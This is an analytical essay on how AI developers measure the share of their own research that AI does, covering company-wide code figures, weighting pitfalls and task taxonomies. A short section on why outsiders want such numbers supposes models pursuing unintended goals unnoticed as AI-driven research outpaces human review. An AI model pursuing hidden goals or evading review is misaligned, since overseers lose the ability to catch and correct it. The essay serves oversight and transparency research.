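# Measuring AI research automation by team and type of work

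## What AI developers report about AI doing their own research

AI research automation means using AI systems to do part of the work of developing and improving AI systems. That work ranges from fixing a bug in a training script to choosing which experiment should get a week on the company's chips. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make Claude, GPT and Gemini, all use their own models for some of this work and have published numbers on how much AI contributes.

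The figure AI developers report for AI's share of the work is usually a company-wide average across all teams and kinds of work. A breakdown would give that share separately for each type of task or each workstream, meaning a body of work with one purpose. An average hides more when these tasks and workstreams differ more, and in an AI company they differ a good deal.

### How a frontier model is made

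A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its training begins with pretraining, usually the largest stage, in which a neural network learns from an enormous amount of data, mostly by predicting what comes next. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists web documents, code, images, audio and video among that model's pretraining data. Routine work on pretraining includes writing a filter that removes junk pages before the model sees them.

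Post-training turns the result into something useful. Staff train the model on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an automatic grader rewards successful attempts. Building these practice tasks, or "environments", is typical post-training work. One employee of a frontier company was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new environments, far more than he could have made alone, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025.

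Infrastructure is the software and computing clusters on which training, experiments and customer services run. Much of the daily work is finding out why something broke. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude the problem, and in about two hours Claude traced it to one obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. This work would normally have taken two to three days.

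Evaluation and safety staff build and run tests of what models can do and how they behave. For example, they might write questions that test whether a new model will help someone break into a computer network. Product code is the software for the services a company sells, such as its apps and billing pages, and a typical task is fixing a broken export button. This repair doesn't make the next model more capable, but it can count towards the company's share of AI-written code just as a change to the training software does.

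The workstreams that lead to a new model depend on one another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a chain in which researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add the successful ideas to a core training run. A failure at any step can delay the rest. Each workstream includes both engineering, such as writing code and keeping runs going, and research, such as deciding which experiments to run and what their results mean. At the time of the CSET workshop, AI appeared to help most with engineering, especially coding.

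### The published figures

Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged (accepted) into the company's shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code, an AI coding agent that carries out tasks in many steps using tools such as a code editor.

Anthropic's leaders have also put Claude's share at 90% or more. A footnote to the essay explains that this estimate includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers only lines merged to production. That exclusion matters for measuring research automation, since plenty of research code serves one experiment and never reaches production. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative even for production code, because its system for tracing lines to Claude has gaps and the lines it does not trace to Claude include machine-generated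 files that no human typed.

The essay's other well-known figure is an 8-fold increase in code output. Anthropic writes that the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The essay's introduction, however, says that engineers "on average" ship 8 times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The two claims are unlikely to both be exact, because by Anthropic's own account output per engineer was flat through 2024 and began to climb in 2025, which makes the 2021–2025 average higher than the 2024 level. If output in 2025 had averaged double the old level, for instance, 8 times the 2021–2025 average would be 9.6 times the 2024 level. Anthropic does not explain the discrepancy. The introduction appears to be loosely worded, and the 2024 baseline is safer to quote.

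Anthropic acknowledges the larger weakness, that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and calls the 8-fold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". By a rough calculation, if an engineer merges 8 times as much code as in 2024 and up to a fifth of it is not Claude's, the remainder could be as much as 1.6 times everything that engineer merged in 2024. It seems unlikely that engineers who now hand most of their coding to Claude write more code themselves than before, so gaps in tracing and machine-generated files probably make up a good part of that remainder. The essay does not break down the 8-fold figure or Claude's share of the code by team.

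OpenAI measures agent use in hours and reports that, as of mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, with a workday set at eight hours. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human day. The agents run in parallel, and the count includes subagents started by other agents, so four agents working for a little over six hours each would reach that total. Until June 2026, total agent time was below total human time.

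OpenAI's figures cover only its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects there, so their scope is narrower than that of Anthropic's figures for its codebase. OpenAI says its metrics cover most but not all use of coding agents. An hour of agent running time may yield a week's worth of human work or nothing at all, so the ratio of 3.1 to 1 does not show that AI does three quarters of the research, and OpenAI does not claim that it does. Some of the human hours in the ratio go into steering the agents. Over the six months before the report, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind metrics like these, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck, and because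 computing power is limited.

Google's figure is the broadest and most loosely defined. In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024 and 50% in the autumn of 2025 (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated*, 2026). *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives the fuller wording, which adds that engineers approve the code. Pichai did not specify whether the 75% refers to lines, accepted suggestions or whole changes. The figure also covers all of Google, including engineers who work on Search, Maps and Android, so we can infer very little from it about how much AI contributes to building Gemini.

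A later, second-hand account suggests that people can still do a lot of the work when AI writes most of the code. According to *递归自我改进* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, AI writes more than 75% of Google's production code, but only 11.9% of pull requests (proposed code changes) involve very little human interaction.

Google has given mixed signals about AI's effect on research itself. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though some components of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. About seven weeks later, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu said recursive self-improvement had played a major part in the lab's recent progress and faster launches, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).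 Strictly, recursive self-improvement means AI systems developing their own more capable successors without human direction, but the article uses it for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next model. Even in this weaker sense, his claim is hard to reconcile with the report's finding unless a great deal changed in those weeks or the two were based on different measures.

### Share, usage, time and uplift

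Part of the confusion comes from comparing different kinds of numbers. Anthropic's 80% and Google's 75% are the shares of output that came from AI. Other figures measure how much AI people use. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used more than $600 of AI computation a day by mid-August, at customer prices, and that the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000. The 3.1 agent-workdays measure time, as does the claim in The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* that agents and developers at Google finished a complex code migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier.

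Uplift is how much more a person or team produces with AI than without it. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams. The median estimate was that they produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as they would have without AI on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought hard about the question, and research by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has shown that developers can overestimate how much AI improves their productivity. The 8-fold rise in merged code compares output in 2024 and 2026 rather than output with and without AI, so other changes at Anthropic may have contributed to it.

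The four measures can give very different results for the same work. Suppose an engineer used to write 1,000 lines of code and finish one feature in a five-day week. Now, in a 40-hour week, she writes 1,000 lines herself and her agents write another 4,000, running for a total of 60 hours at a cost of $2,000. Half of the agents' lines are tests and small tools she would not otherwise have written, and checking all the code takes much of the time she saves, so the feature takes four days instead of five. AI's share of output is 80%, usage is $2,000 a week, the time measure is 1.5 agent-workdays per human workday, and the uplift on the feature is 1.25.

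All of these describe her week correctly, but only the last directly concerns how fast the work gets done. It is also the hardest to measure, because nobody can observe the same engineer doing the same week's work without AI. Companies can get shares, spending and running time from their own logs, which may be why they tend to publish those numbers.

### Why outsiders want these numbers

The first reason is the pace of AI progress. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the gains could compound. In the extreme case, capabilities would grow very fast, which the computer scientist I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1964. Participants in the CSET workshop disagreed widely on how likely this is, but Toner and colleagues report broad agreement that it is possible and warrants preparation now, partly because much of the acceleration could happen out of sight, inside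 companies that use their newest models before releasing them. Watching released models is not enough to catch the acceleration early. METR (2026) points out that a speed-up becomes visible only once a finished model has the new capabilities, and that working out how much of it is due to AI means separating out the contributions of human researchers and computing power. Data on the research itself could give earlier warning, though METR cautions that reports of AI's contributions are biased towards successes.

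The other main worry at the workshop is human oversight. Researchers already struggle to understand everything today's models produce. As AI does more of the research, Toner and colleagues expect fewer results that humans can easily follow, and less time to review them because of competitive pressure to move fast. Companies would then find it harder to notice faults in their own systems, including a model that pursues unintended goals. Governments and the public would also have less time to react.

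Some proposals would also limit AI-driven AI development, or at least make a limit possible. A 2026 joint statement, which Anthropic co-founder Clark reproduced on his website, warns that capabilities may outpace people's ability to understand or control them, and that society may need "the option to buy time". Anthropic writes that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and that a credible pause must specify what triggers it and what lifts it. A trigger based on how much of the research AI is doing needs an agreed measure, and the three companies currently count different things.

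Toner and colleagues suggest that better data may not settle the argument. People who expect an explosion and people who expect a plateau start from different assumptions about how AI research works, and both may be able to fit the same new figures into their view. The workshop's organisers still concluded that more systematic indicators would give a significantly clearer picture. They found that, as of January 2026, the public depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release, and that the first transparency laws for frontier AI did not focus on research automation.

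## What a company-wide average can and cannot show

Anthropic's figure of more than 80% and Google's of 75% are both weighted averages, even if neither company presents them that way. Each workstream has its own AI share. The company-wide figure multiplies each share by the workstream's weight, meaning how much that workstream counts in the total, and adds up the results. With w for a weight and s for AI's share:

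average = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

When a company counts lines of code, a workstream's weight in the company-wide average is its share of all the lines. A team that writes a lot of code therefore pulls the average towards its own figure, even if its work has little to do with making better models.

### An invented company

The company in this example is invented, as are all its numbers.

| Workstream | Weight (share of lines) | AI's share of those lines | Points added to the average |
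|---|---|---|---|
| Product code | 65% | 90% | 58.5 |
| Infrastructure | 20% | 80% | 16.0 |
| Evaluation and safety | 7% | 70% | 4.9 |
| Post-training | 5% | 50% | 2.5 |
| Pretraining | 3% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Whole company | 100% | | 82.5 |

Suppose AI's share of pretraining code rises from 20% to 80%. Anyone watching for AI that speeds up its own development would want to know. But pretraining accounts for only 3% of the company's lines of code, so the company-wide average rises by just 1.8 points, from 82.5% to 84.3%. The average would rise by the same amount if AI's share of product code went from 90% to about 92.8%.

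If every share returns to its original value and the product teams write twice as much code, perhaps because the company is launching a new app, product code makes up 130 of every 165 lines and the average rises to 85.5%. That is a bigger rise than the one from pretraining, although AI's share of the work has not increased in any workstream.

The average can also fall while AI does more of every type of work. Suppose AI's share of each type rises by 5 points, but the company shifts towards research, so that the weights become 40% for product code, 25% for infrastructure, 10% for evaluation and safety, 15% for post-training and 10% for pretraining. The average then drops to 77.5%.

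The choice of weights changes the average even when AI's share of each type of work stays the same. If staff spend 35% of their hours on product code, 25% on infrastructure, 10% on evaluation and safety, 18% on post-training and 12% on pretraining, then weighting the original shares by hours gives 69.9%. For the same week, the company could truthfully report either 82.5%, the fraction of code that AI wrote, or 69.9%, which is closer to how much AI contributes to the code where people spend their time. Weighting by computing power would give a third figure, and pretraining would probably account for far more than 3% of the weight.

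### Mix effects and Simpson's paradox

The rise from doubling product code is a mix effect, meaning that the average changed because the weights shifted, not because anything changed within a workstream. When the company shifts towards research, the mix effect lowers the average while a real change raises it, and the two are easy to separate. With the old weights, a 5-point rise in every share takes the average from 82.5% to 87.5%. Switching to the new weights then lowers it by 10 points, to 77.5%.

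Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. A trend that appears in every group reverses when the groups are combined. The average is calculated correctly, but a reader would be wrong to take its fall as evidence that AI is doing less.

This could well happen at a real AI company. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of researchers' effort. If they do, an average weighted by staff hours will give increasing weight to the tasks where AI does least, and it could level off or fall while automation keeps advancing.

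An average weighted by lines of code may drift upward, because AI makes some kinds of code very quick to write. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median answers on how much more value they produced ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR had expected such a gap, because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick to do with it but matter less, such as building an interactive dashboard for data they could have looked at in a plain chart. If a company's staff do a lot of this, AI's share of the code goes up even if the way they do their core work hasn't changed.

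A change in the mix of people can also move the average. Kwa (2026), in a note published by METR, points out that Anthropic's figure for code per person includes everyone who wrote code in the previous twelve months. If salespeople started coding, they would lower the average unless they wrote more code than a typical engineer or researcher. Kwa thinks such changes are unlikely to explain much of the 8-fold rise, but outsiders cannot check this.

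Anthropic reports Claude's success rate separately for trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended coding tasks. This reduces the effect of changes in the mix of tasks, though Anthropic warns that changes in workload can still make the rates fluctuate. On open-ended tasks, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A single success rate over all tasks might have barely moved if staff had responded to Claude's progress by giving it harder problems.

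A company could also remove mix effects between workstreams by calculating the average with last year's weights, much as statistical offices hold a basket of goods fixed when they measure inflation. It would not have to publish any team's figure. The invented company would then report a rise to 87.5% instead of a fall to 77.5%. This takes little effort, but the average would still hide large changes in small workstreams. Pretraining's jump from 20% to 80% would still add only 1.8 points.

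### The method of bounds

An outsider who knew the average and the weights could use the method of bounds to set limits on the possible value for one workstream. The sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis described the general method in 1953. Election researchers use it when they know a precinct's turnout and its racial make-up but not how many people in each racial group voted.

The method assumes the most extreme possible values for everything else. To find the smallest share of product code that AI could have written in the invented company, we assume AI wrote all the other code. That code is 35% of all lines, so it contributes 35 of the average's 82.5 points, and product code must contribute the other 47.5. Product code is 65% of all lines, so AI must have written at least 47.5/65 of it, or about 73%. The upper limit is 100%, because product code would then contribute only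 65 points and the other code could contribute the remaining 17.5. An outsider who knows the average and the weights can therefore tell that AI wrote between about 73% and 100% of the product code, which is a fairly informative range.

If AI wrote 82.5% of the company's lines of code, its share of infrastructure code could be anywhere from 12.5% to 100%, and its share of pretraining code anywhere from 0% to 100%. Pretraining is only 3% of the lines, so the average could be 82.5% whether AI wrote all of the pretraining code or none of it. The range is also 0% to 100% for post-training and evaluation, so the average does not narrow down AI's share in any of these three workstreams.

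A company-wide average above 50% doesn't limit the possible AI share in any workstream whose weight is smaller than the gap between the average and 100%. In the invented company, that gap is 17.5 points. If we take Anthropic's figure as exactly 80%, AI could have written all or none of the code in any workstream that makes up less than a fifth of the merged lines. For Google's 75%, the cut-off is a quarter. Code for developing Gemini probably falls below that cut-off, and if it does, Google's figure alone is compatible with any AI share in that code.

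Any value within these limits is logically possible, but some are much more plausible than others. It would be strange for AI to write nearly all of a company's product code and none of its pretraining code, but that judgement comes from other knowledge about AI and coding. Even if we assume that pretraining has the lowest AI share of the five workstreams, the range only narrows to between 0% and 82.5%. Election researchers can often narrow their ranges further by comparing thousands of precincts with different populations, but a company-wide average is a single observation.

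The average becomes informative about small workstreams when it is very close to 100%. In the invented company, an average of 97% or less is possible even if AI wrote none of the pretraining code. If the average is 99%, AI must have written at least two thirds of that code.

### The argument for a breakdown

The argument for publishing figures by workstream rests on three premises:

1. AI's share of the work differs between workstreams.
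2. Some workstreams matter more than others for the pace and safety of AI development.
3. The average does not let outsiders recover the differences.

If all three premises hold, a company that publishes only an average is leaving out something outsiders need to know. The arithmetic above establishes the third, at least for small workstreams, though critics can still reply that nobody needs to recover the differences. The other two depend on facts about AI companies, and the evidence for them is limited.

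The clearest sign that teams within a company differ comes from a dispute over an Anthropic figure. In October 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was writing 90% of the code within the company, then added that this was true on many teams but not uniformly. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, concluded from this and from conversations with Anthropic staff that AI wrote about 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams and something like 50% across the company. If the teams at 90% had merged 30% of the lines, for instance, the others would have averaged about 33%. The 50% is an outsider's estimate, and Anthropic's average has risen a lot since then. Still, it suggests that teams in one company can be very far apart, and that people can easily mistake the leading teams' figure for the company average.

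Teams also use AI for different things. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in 2025, the security team was using Claude to analyse unfamiliar code, while alignment and safety staff used it to visualise their data. These teams may or may not also differ in how much of their work AI does. The comparison that matters most for safety is between safety teams and other teams, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues wrote in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that it was unclear whether AI improves productivity as much on safety teams.

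A company-wide average can still track the trend in automation if workstreams start at different levels but rise together. OpenAI has some evidence that they do. It sorted the text its researchers' coding agents produced by type of research work, using a list of more than sixty tasks from Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), and every category grew between January and August 2026. But these figures measure how much people used agents, which can grow everywhere while AI's share of the work rises in only some places. The growth was also uneven, with especially large increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. Agent use grew faster among researchers than on OpenAI's other teams, a difference that a company-wide average would have obscured.

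Another problem with this reply is that even when workstreams rise together, the average is a good guide to the trend only if the weights also stay constant. In the invented company, every share rose by exactly 5 points, but the average fell because the weights changed.

Some workstreams may matter more than others, and Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives one reason. The parts of a process that have not sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. Suppose a new model takes 100 days of work, done one step after another, and 12 of those days go on pretraining research. If AI makes the other 88 days of work ten times faster, the whole job takes 20.8 days and is 4.8 times faster. Even if the other work took no time, the 12 days would remain, limiting the speed-up to about 8.3 times. Only faster pretraining research could then shorten the job further. Real workstreams overlap, so the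 numbers would differ, but bottlenecks like this do occur in practice. At Anthropic, human code review became one once AI helped staff write more code.

This is also why it is hard to convert the share of work done by AI into a speedup. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) notes that AI doing 90% of the work can be far less useful than staff working ten times as fast. Much depends on what the other 10% involves, and on whether people spend a lot of their time learning enough about a problem to tell the AI what to do.

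Product and infrastructure work also contributes to research. Anthropic sells Claude Code as a product, and its own engineers use it to build new models. OpenAI employees report that agents are very good at troubleshooting research infrastructure, and one team there stopped holding office hours for researchers who needed help with their experiments. An average dominated by product code and infrastructure work may therefore contain more information about research than those labels suggest.

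I think this objection is right about the connections between workstreams, but it doesn't justify using the average. The connections are a reason to give infrastructure more weight than a naive view of research would. The average instead weights it by lines of code, and nobody has argued that a line of billing code contributes as much to the next model as a line of training code. Readers need to see the workstreams separately to decide how much each contributes.

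Chan and colleagues suggest comparing productivity gains on safety and pretraining teams, because safeguards could fall behind if AI speeds up capabilities work more than safety work. They think this is a real possibility, since progress on safety is harder to measure and so may be harder to accelerate. A company-wide average cannot show this difference, because changes in one type of work can offset changes in another. In the invented company, AI's share of evaluation and safety code could fall from 70% to 40% while its share of product code rose from 90% to about 93%, and the average would not change.

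A breakdown by workstream can also miss important changes. Chan and colleagues warn that AI might automate most tasks while one human activity, such as setting the direction of research, still limits progress. Automating that last activity could speed up progress dramatically but barely change the metrics. Direction-setting happens inside every workstream, so a figure for pretraining as a whole might obscure the change almost as much as a company-wide figure would. Splitting by type of task helps, but weighting tasks by the amount of text produced is again a problem. A decision about which experiment to run may take a paragraph, while the code for the experiment may take thousands of lines. Even if AI took over all of OpenAI's high-level planning, planning might still be a small fraction of the text its agents produce.

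For some purposes, a company can measure the overall pace of AI progress instead of breaking down automation by team and type of work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 judges that pace directly and reports no sustained doubling because of AI. If that judgement is sound, it answers the question about pace better than any set of figures for the share of code written by AI. But it doesn't show where a speed-up comes from or whether safety work is keeping up.

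An average also has practical advantages: a company can calculate it from existing logs without first agreeing on which team owns each file, and cannot change it by relabeling work. Chan and colleagues caution that companies may define categories differently, which would make their breakdowns hard to compare. This is a serious problem, though a company reporting an average also has to decide what to include, such as whether to count throwaway scripts.

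### What one number can support

Kwa makes the best case for getting a useful conclusion out of a company-wide figure. He starts from Anthropic's 8-fold rise in merged code per person and asks how much more research a typical researcher now gets done. His simplest model comes from economics and is called Cobb-Douglas. It treats research output as a combination of code and everything else a researcher produces:

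research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

If code rises 8-fold and the amount of other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^β, where β is the fraction of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable, which gives an uplift of about 2.8.

The uplift estimate hardly changes over a wide range of assumptions about how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If extra code is of little use without more thinking and writing to go with it, researchers will shift their time away from coding. AI must then have made coding at least 23 times faster, by Kwa's calculation, to produce an 8-fold rise in code. The time this frees up goes into other work, and uplift is about 2.75. If extra code is a good substitute for other work, researchers will spend most of their time coding,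 so a much smaller speed-up is enough to explain the 8-fold rise, and uplift is about 2.9. The estimate is this stable partly by luck, because it is most stable when code output has grown by a factor of about 7.4, which happens to be close to 8.

The average therefore seems informative, but the uplift estimate becomes less certain once the work is split up. When Kwa assumes that AI speeds up routine code more than high-stakes code, uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If researchers used to divide their coding time equally between the two kinds, the 8-fold average is compatible with AI speeding up routine code about 23-fold and high-stakes code only 2.8-fold. If AI also writes wordier code, so that the true increase is about 4.4-fold, uplift falls to around 2. Kwa's own central estimate is 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

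Anthropic's 8-fold figure covers people who contribute code across the company, but Kwa applies it to researchers. For a breakdown by team and type of work, this is the weakest step in his estimate. If product engineers account for most of the rise in code output, researchers' output may have risen less. In his simplest model, uplift drops below 2 if researchers' output rose less than 4-fold, and to about 1.9 if it rose 8-fold but they spent only 30% of their time coding before AI.

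Even among researchers, an average can overstate the typical gain. Suppose two halves of the research staff start out merging the same amount of code, then one half merges 15 times as much and the other merges no more than before. The average rise is still 8-fold, but the model gives an uplift of 3.9 for the first half and 1 (no gain) for the second, which averages 2.4 instead of 2.8. If the second half works on pretraining, its lack of uplift matters more than the difference between 2.4 and 2.8. Separate figures for each research team's code output and coding time would largely show how gains differ between teams, and Anthropic could collect them without changing Kwa's method.

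### The cost in sample size

Breaking a survey down by workstream makes each result less certain because each group has fewer respondents. Anthropic's March 2026 poll had 130 respondents. If they were a random sample of a much larger staff, and half had said that AI at least quadrupled their output, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 130), or about 9 points either way. If they were split into five groups of 26, the margin for each group would be about 19 points, so a result of 50% would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 31% to 69%.

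Comparisons between groups are even less precise, because both groups' figures are uncertain. Two groups of 26 would have to differ by about 27 points before the difference could be clearly distinguished from chance. To bring the margin for every group back to 9 points, Anthropic would need 130 answers from each, or 650 in all. Assuming equal groups is also optimistic. If the invented company drew its 130 respondents in proportion to staff hours, only about 16 would work on pretraining, and their margin would be around 25 points.

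Some company surveys are too small to break down by group. According to METR, the surveys in Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, which gives a margin of error of more than 20 points even for the whole group. METR's own survey had 349 respondents, but only 71 were researchers. The margin for a 50% share is about 5 points for the full sample and 12 for the researchers. Neither figure accounts for the bias from who chose to answer. METR recommends that AI companies make sure their samples are large enough, which matters more when the results are broken down.

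These margins of error apply when respondents are a small part of a large population, which is often untrue of a specialised team. If 26 people answer out of a team of 40, the margin shrinks from 19 points to about 12, and if all 40 answer there is no sampling error. A company could therefore survey everyone in its small research teams and a sample of its large product teams. METR also suggests asking managers, or staff who study productivity, because they may give more grounded estimates than people judging their own work. Surveying more people would not correct errors in such self-assessments. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average.

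Small groups make survey results less precise, but they don't affect the precision of figures from complete logs, such as AI's share of merged lines or the hours that agents run. A company that can trace every line to a person or an AI can count pretraining code as exactly as product code. Whether a survey can detect a difference between small groups depends on its size. With groups of 26, a survey would probably miss the 10-point gap between product code and infrastructure in the invented company, but it would be very unlikely to miss the 70-point gap between product code and pretraining.

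## Teams, stages and tasks as ways to divide the work

A company that wants to publish more than an average first has to decide how to divide the work. It could divide it by team, following the organisation chart, or by stage of model development, from pretraining through post-training to release. It could also use the type of task, such as writing code or choosing experiments, regardless of who does it, or the resource used, with separate figures for staff time, computing power and money. The same day's work can fall into very different categories depending on the choice.

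### One engineer's day

An imaginary engineer on an infrastructure team spends eight hours working with a coding agent on a pretraining run that crashed overnight. She and two pretraining researchers take an hour to decide which saved copy of the model to restart from. She directs the agent for four hours as it searches the logs, reproduces the crash on a small test cluster and gets the run going again. She spends two hours checking and merging the agent's patch and one hour writing up the failure.

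| Division | Where her day goes | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Infrastructure: 8 hours | All of the work was for pretraining |
| Stage | Pretraining: 8 hours | Most of it was troubleshooting, not research into better pretraining |
| Type of task | Restoring the run: 4 hours; code: 2; deciding: 1; writing up: 1 | Which stage the work was for |
| Resource | 8 hours of staff time, the agent's computing bill and time on the test cluster | What she and the agent did |

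Teams are the easiest to count, because every employee already belongs to one. But if someone on another team does pretraining work, a count by team credits none of it to pretraining. The count would also change if the company moved her to the pretraining team, even if she kept doing the same work. An employee's team is also a poor guide to the tasks they do. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, more than a quarter of the work that staff in business functions did with Codex, the company's coding agent, was engineering or coding.

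Dividing by stage puts her day under pretraining, even though her patch changes software that post-training runs also use. Dividing by workstream has the same problem, because workstreams are defined by purpose and infrastructure serves several purposes. A company would need a rule for such cases. For instance, it could count a fix for a single run towards that run's stage and a fix to shared software as infrastructure.

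A division by resource looks like mere accounting, but it can change how much credit AI gets. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI itself accounted for 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for their experiments. Allowing for this, he puts AI's part at less than half. He uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

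software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

If AI doubles effective labour while computing power stays the same, progress is about 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles its research computing power, progress is twice as fast, and anyone who overlooked the added computing power would credit AI with the whole doubling. Separate figures for labour and computing power would let outsiders check how much of any speed-up at Anthropic came from added computing power.

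### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

Economists usually study automation by task, because a technology can take over some parts of a job and leave others unchanged. For the United States, their standard tool is O*NET, a public database of about 1,000 jobs and the tasks and skills each involves. Its closest match to a researcher at a frontier AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first task listed for that job is analysing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software. That description fits the imaginary engineer's whole day, but it would also fit inventing a new way to train models. O*NET doesn't distinguish between the two, which is understandable because it has to cover an entire economy and its design began long before large language models existed.

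In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, published a first attempt at an equivalent for AI research. Its researchers drew up more than sixty tasks from the literature and their own brainstorming, then grouped them into six phases that follow the research cycle:

- **Decide:** what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- **Design:** research ideas and engineering specifications.
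- **Build:** code and datasets.
- **Run:** training and evaluation runs, the hardware they use, and the systems that serve models to users.
- **Analyse:** experiments, models, how models behave once deployed, and other people's research.
- **Communicate:** findings, feedback, progress and decisions.

Each phase has inputs and outputs. "Run", for example, might start with a finished benchmark and its supporting software and end with a set of results. "Run" has three subcategories. Monitoring runs means watching training, reinforcement learning and evaluation runs in progress, catching problems and getting the runs healthy again. Hardware infrastructure operations means keeping large clusters working, busy and quick to recover. Inference reliability engineering does the same for the systems that answer users' requests. The engineer's four hours with the agent would count as monitoring runs,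 but if a failing chip had caused the problem, some of that time would count as hardware infrastructure operations.

The researchers split a task if it had parts that AI would plausibly automate at very different times. They went into more detail on tasks that need "taste", such as judging whether to give a particular post-training recipe a larger run, because people disagree about how well AI will do at them.

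Epoch AI also considered organising the list by training stage, but decided against it for two reasons. Tasks such as writing code for experiments would appear under several stages, and some tasks would not fit any stage, partly because real training is more complicated than pretraining followed by post-training. These are good reasons if the list should include each task only once, but they are weaker if the aim is to compare stages. Someone who wants to know whether AI writes as much of the experiment code for pretraining as for post-training needs that task to appear under both. Epoch AI says that a division by stage could still be workable.

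The researchers then rated each task on how far they thought current AI had automated it:

| Rating | Label | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally handy for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text, but the work and who does it stay the same |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person does most of the steering and reviews everything |
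| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
| 4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Restoring the crashed run would rate about 3, because the engineer directed the agent closely for four hours. If she had only asked the agent to get the run going and approved its patch, the rating would be 4.

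Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and hopes that a better version could produce a trend to extrapolate. A plain average of the ratings would be a bad way to get that trend because the steps are unequal. Going from 4 to 5 nearly removes the person from the task, while going from 0 to 1 barely changes the job. An average would also give writing a summary memo the same weight as choosing which method to scale up. Epoch AI points out that nobody knows which tasks AI would have to automate to set off an intelligence explosion, and that some tasks may disappear. AIs doing research might not need memos if they can share results in other ways. They might also make progress by methods that look nothing like today's human research, and a list based on human workflows would then miss what mattered.

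An earlier Epoch AI study, *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), reached a similar division by interviewing eight AI researchers and engineers. Their accounts of their work fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments, analysing results, communication and studying other work. These areas were often too broad for predictions about automation. Within running experiments, for example, monitoring a training run seemed relatively easy to automate, but the prospects for organising training across many machines were unclear. High-level planning and interpreting results seemed harder to automate than writing prototype code and debugging, because they require deep reasoning in new situations.

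All eight interviewees expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on tasks such as coding and debugging, but they disagreed about how far it would go. Two thought agents would turn plain-language descriptions into working experiments within five years, while one called a 20–50% gain in productivity an extremely optimistic upper limit. Less than two years later, the median answer in Anthropic's staff poll was a 4-fold gain. Even if the true gain was much smaller, the interviewees seem to have predicted which tasks AI would take on first better than how soon it would do so.

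### Where OpenAI's agent tokens go

Within three months of the taxonomy's publication, OpenAI had used it to classify the output of its researchers' agents, measured in tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes). In January 2026, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total.

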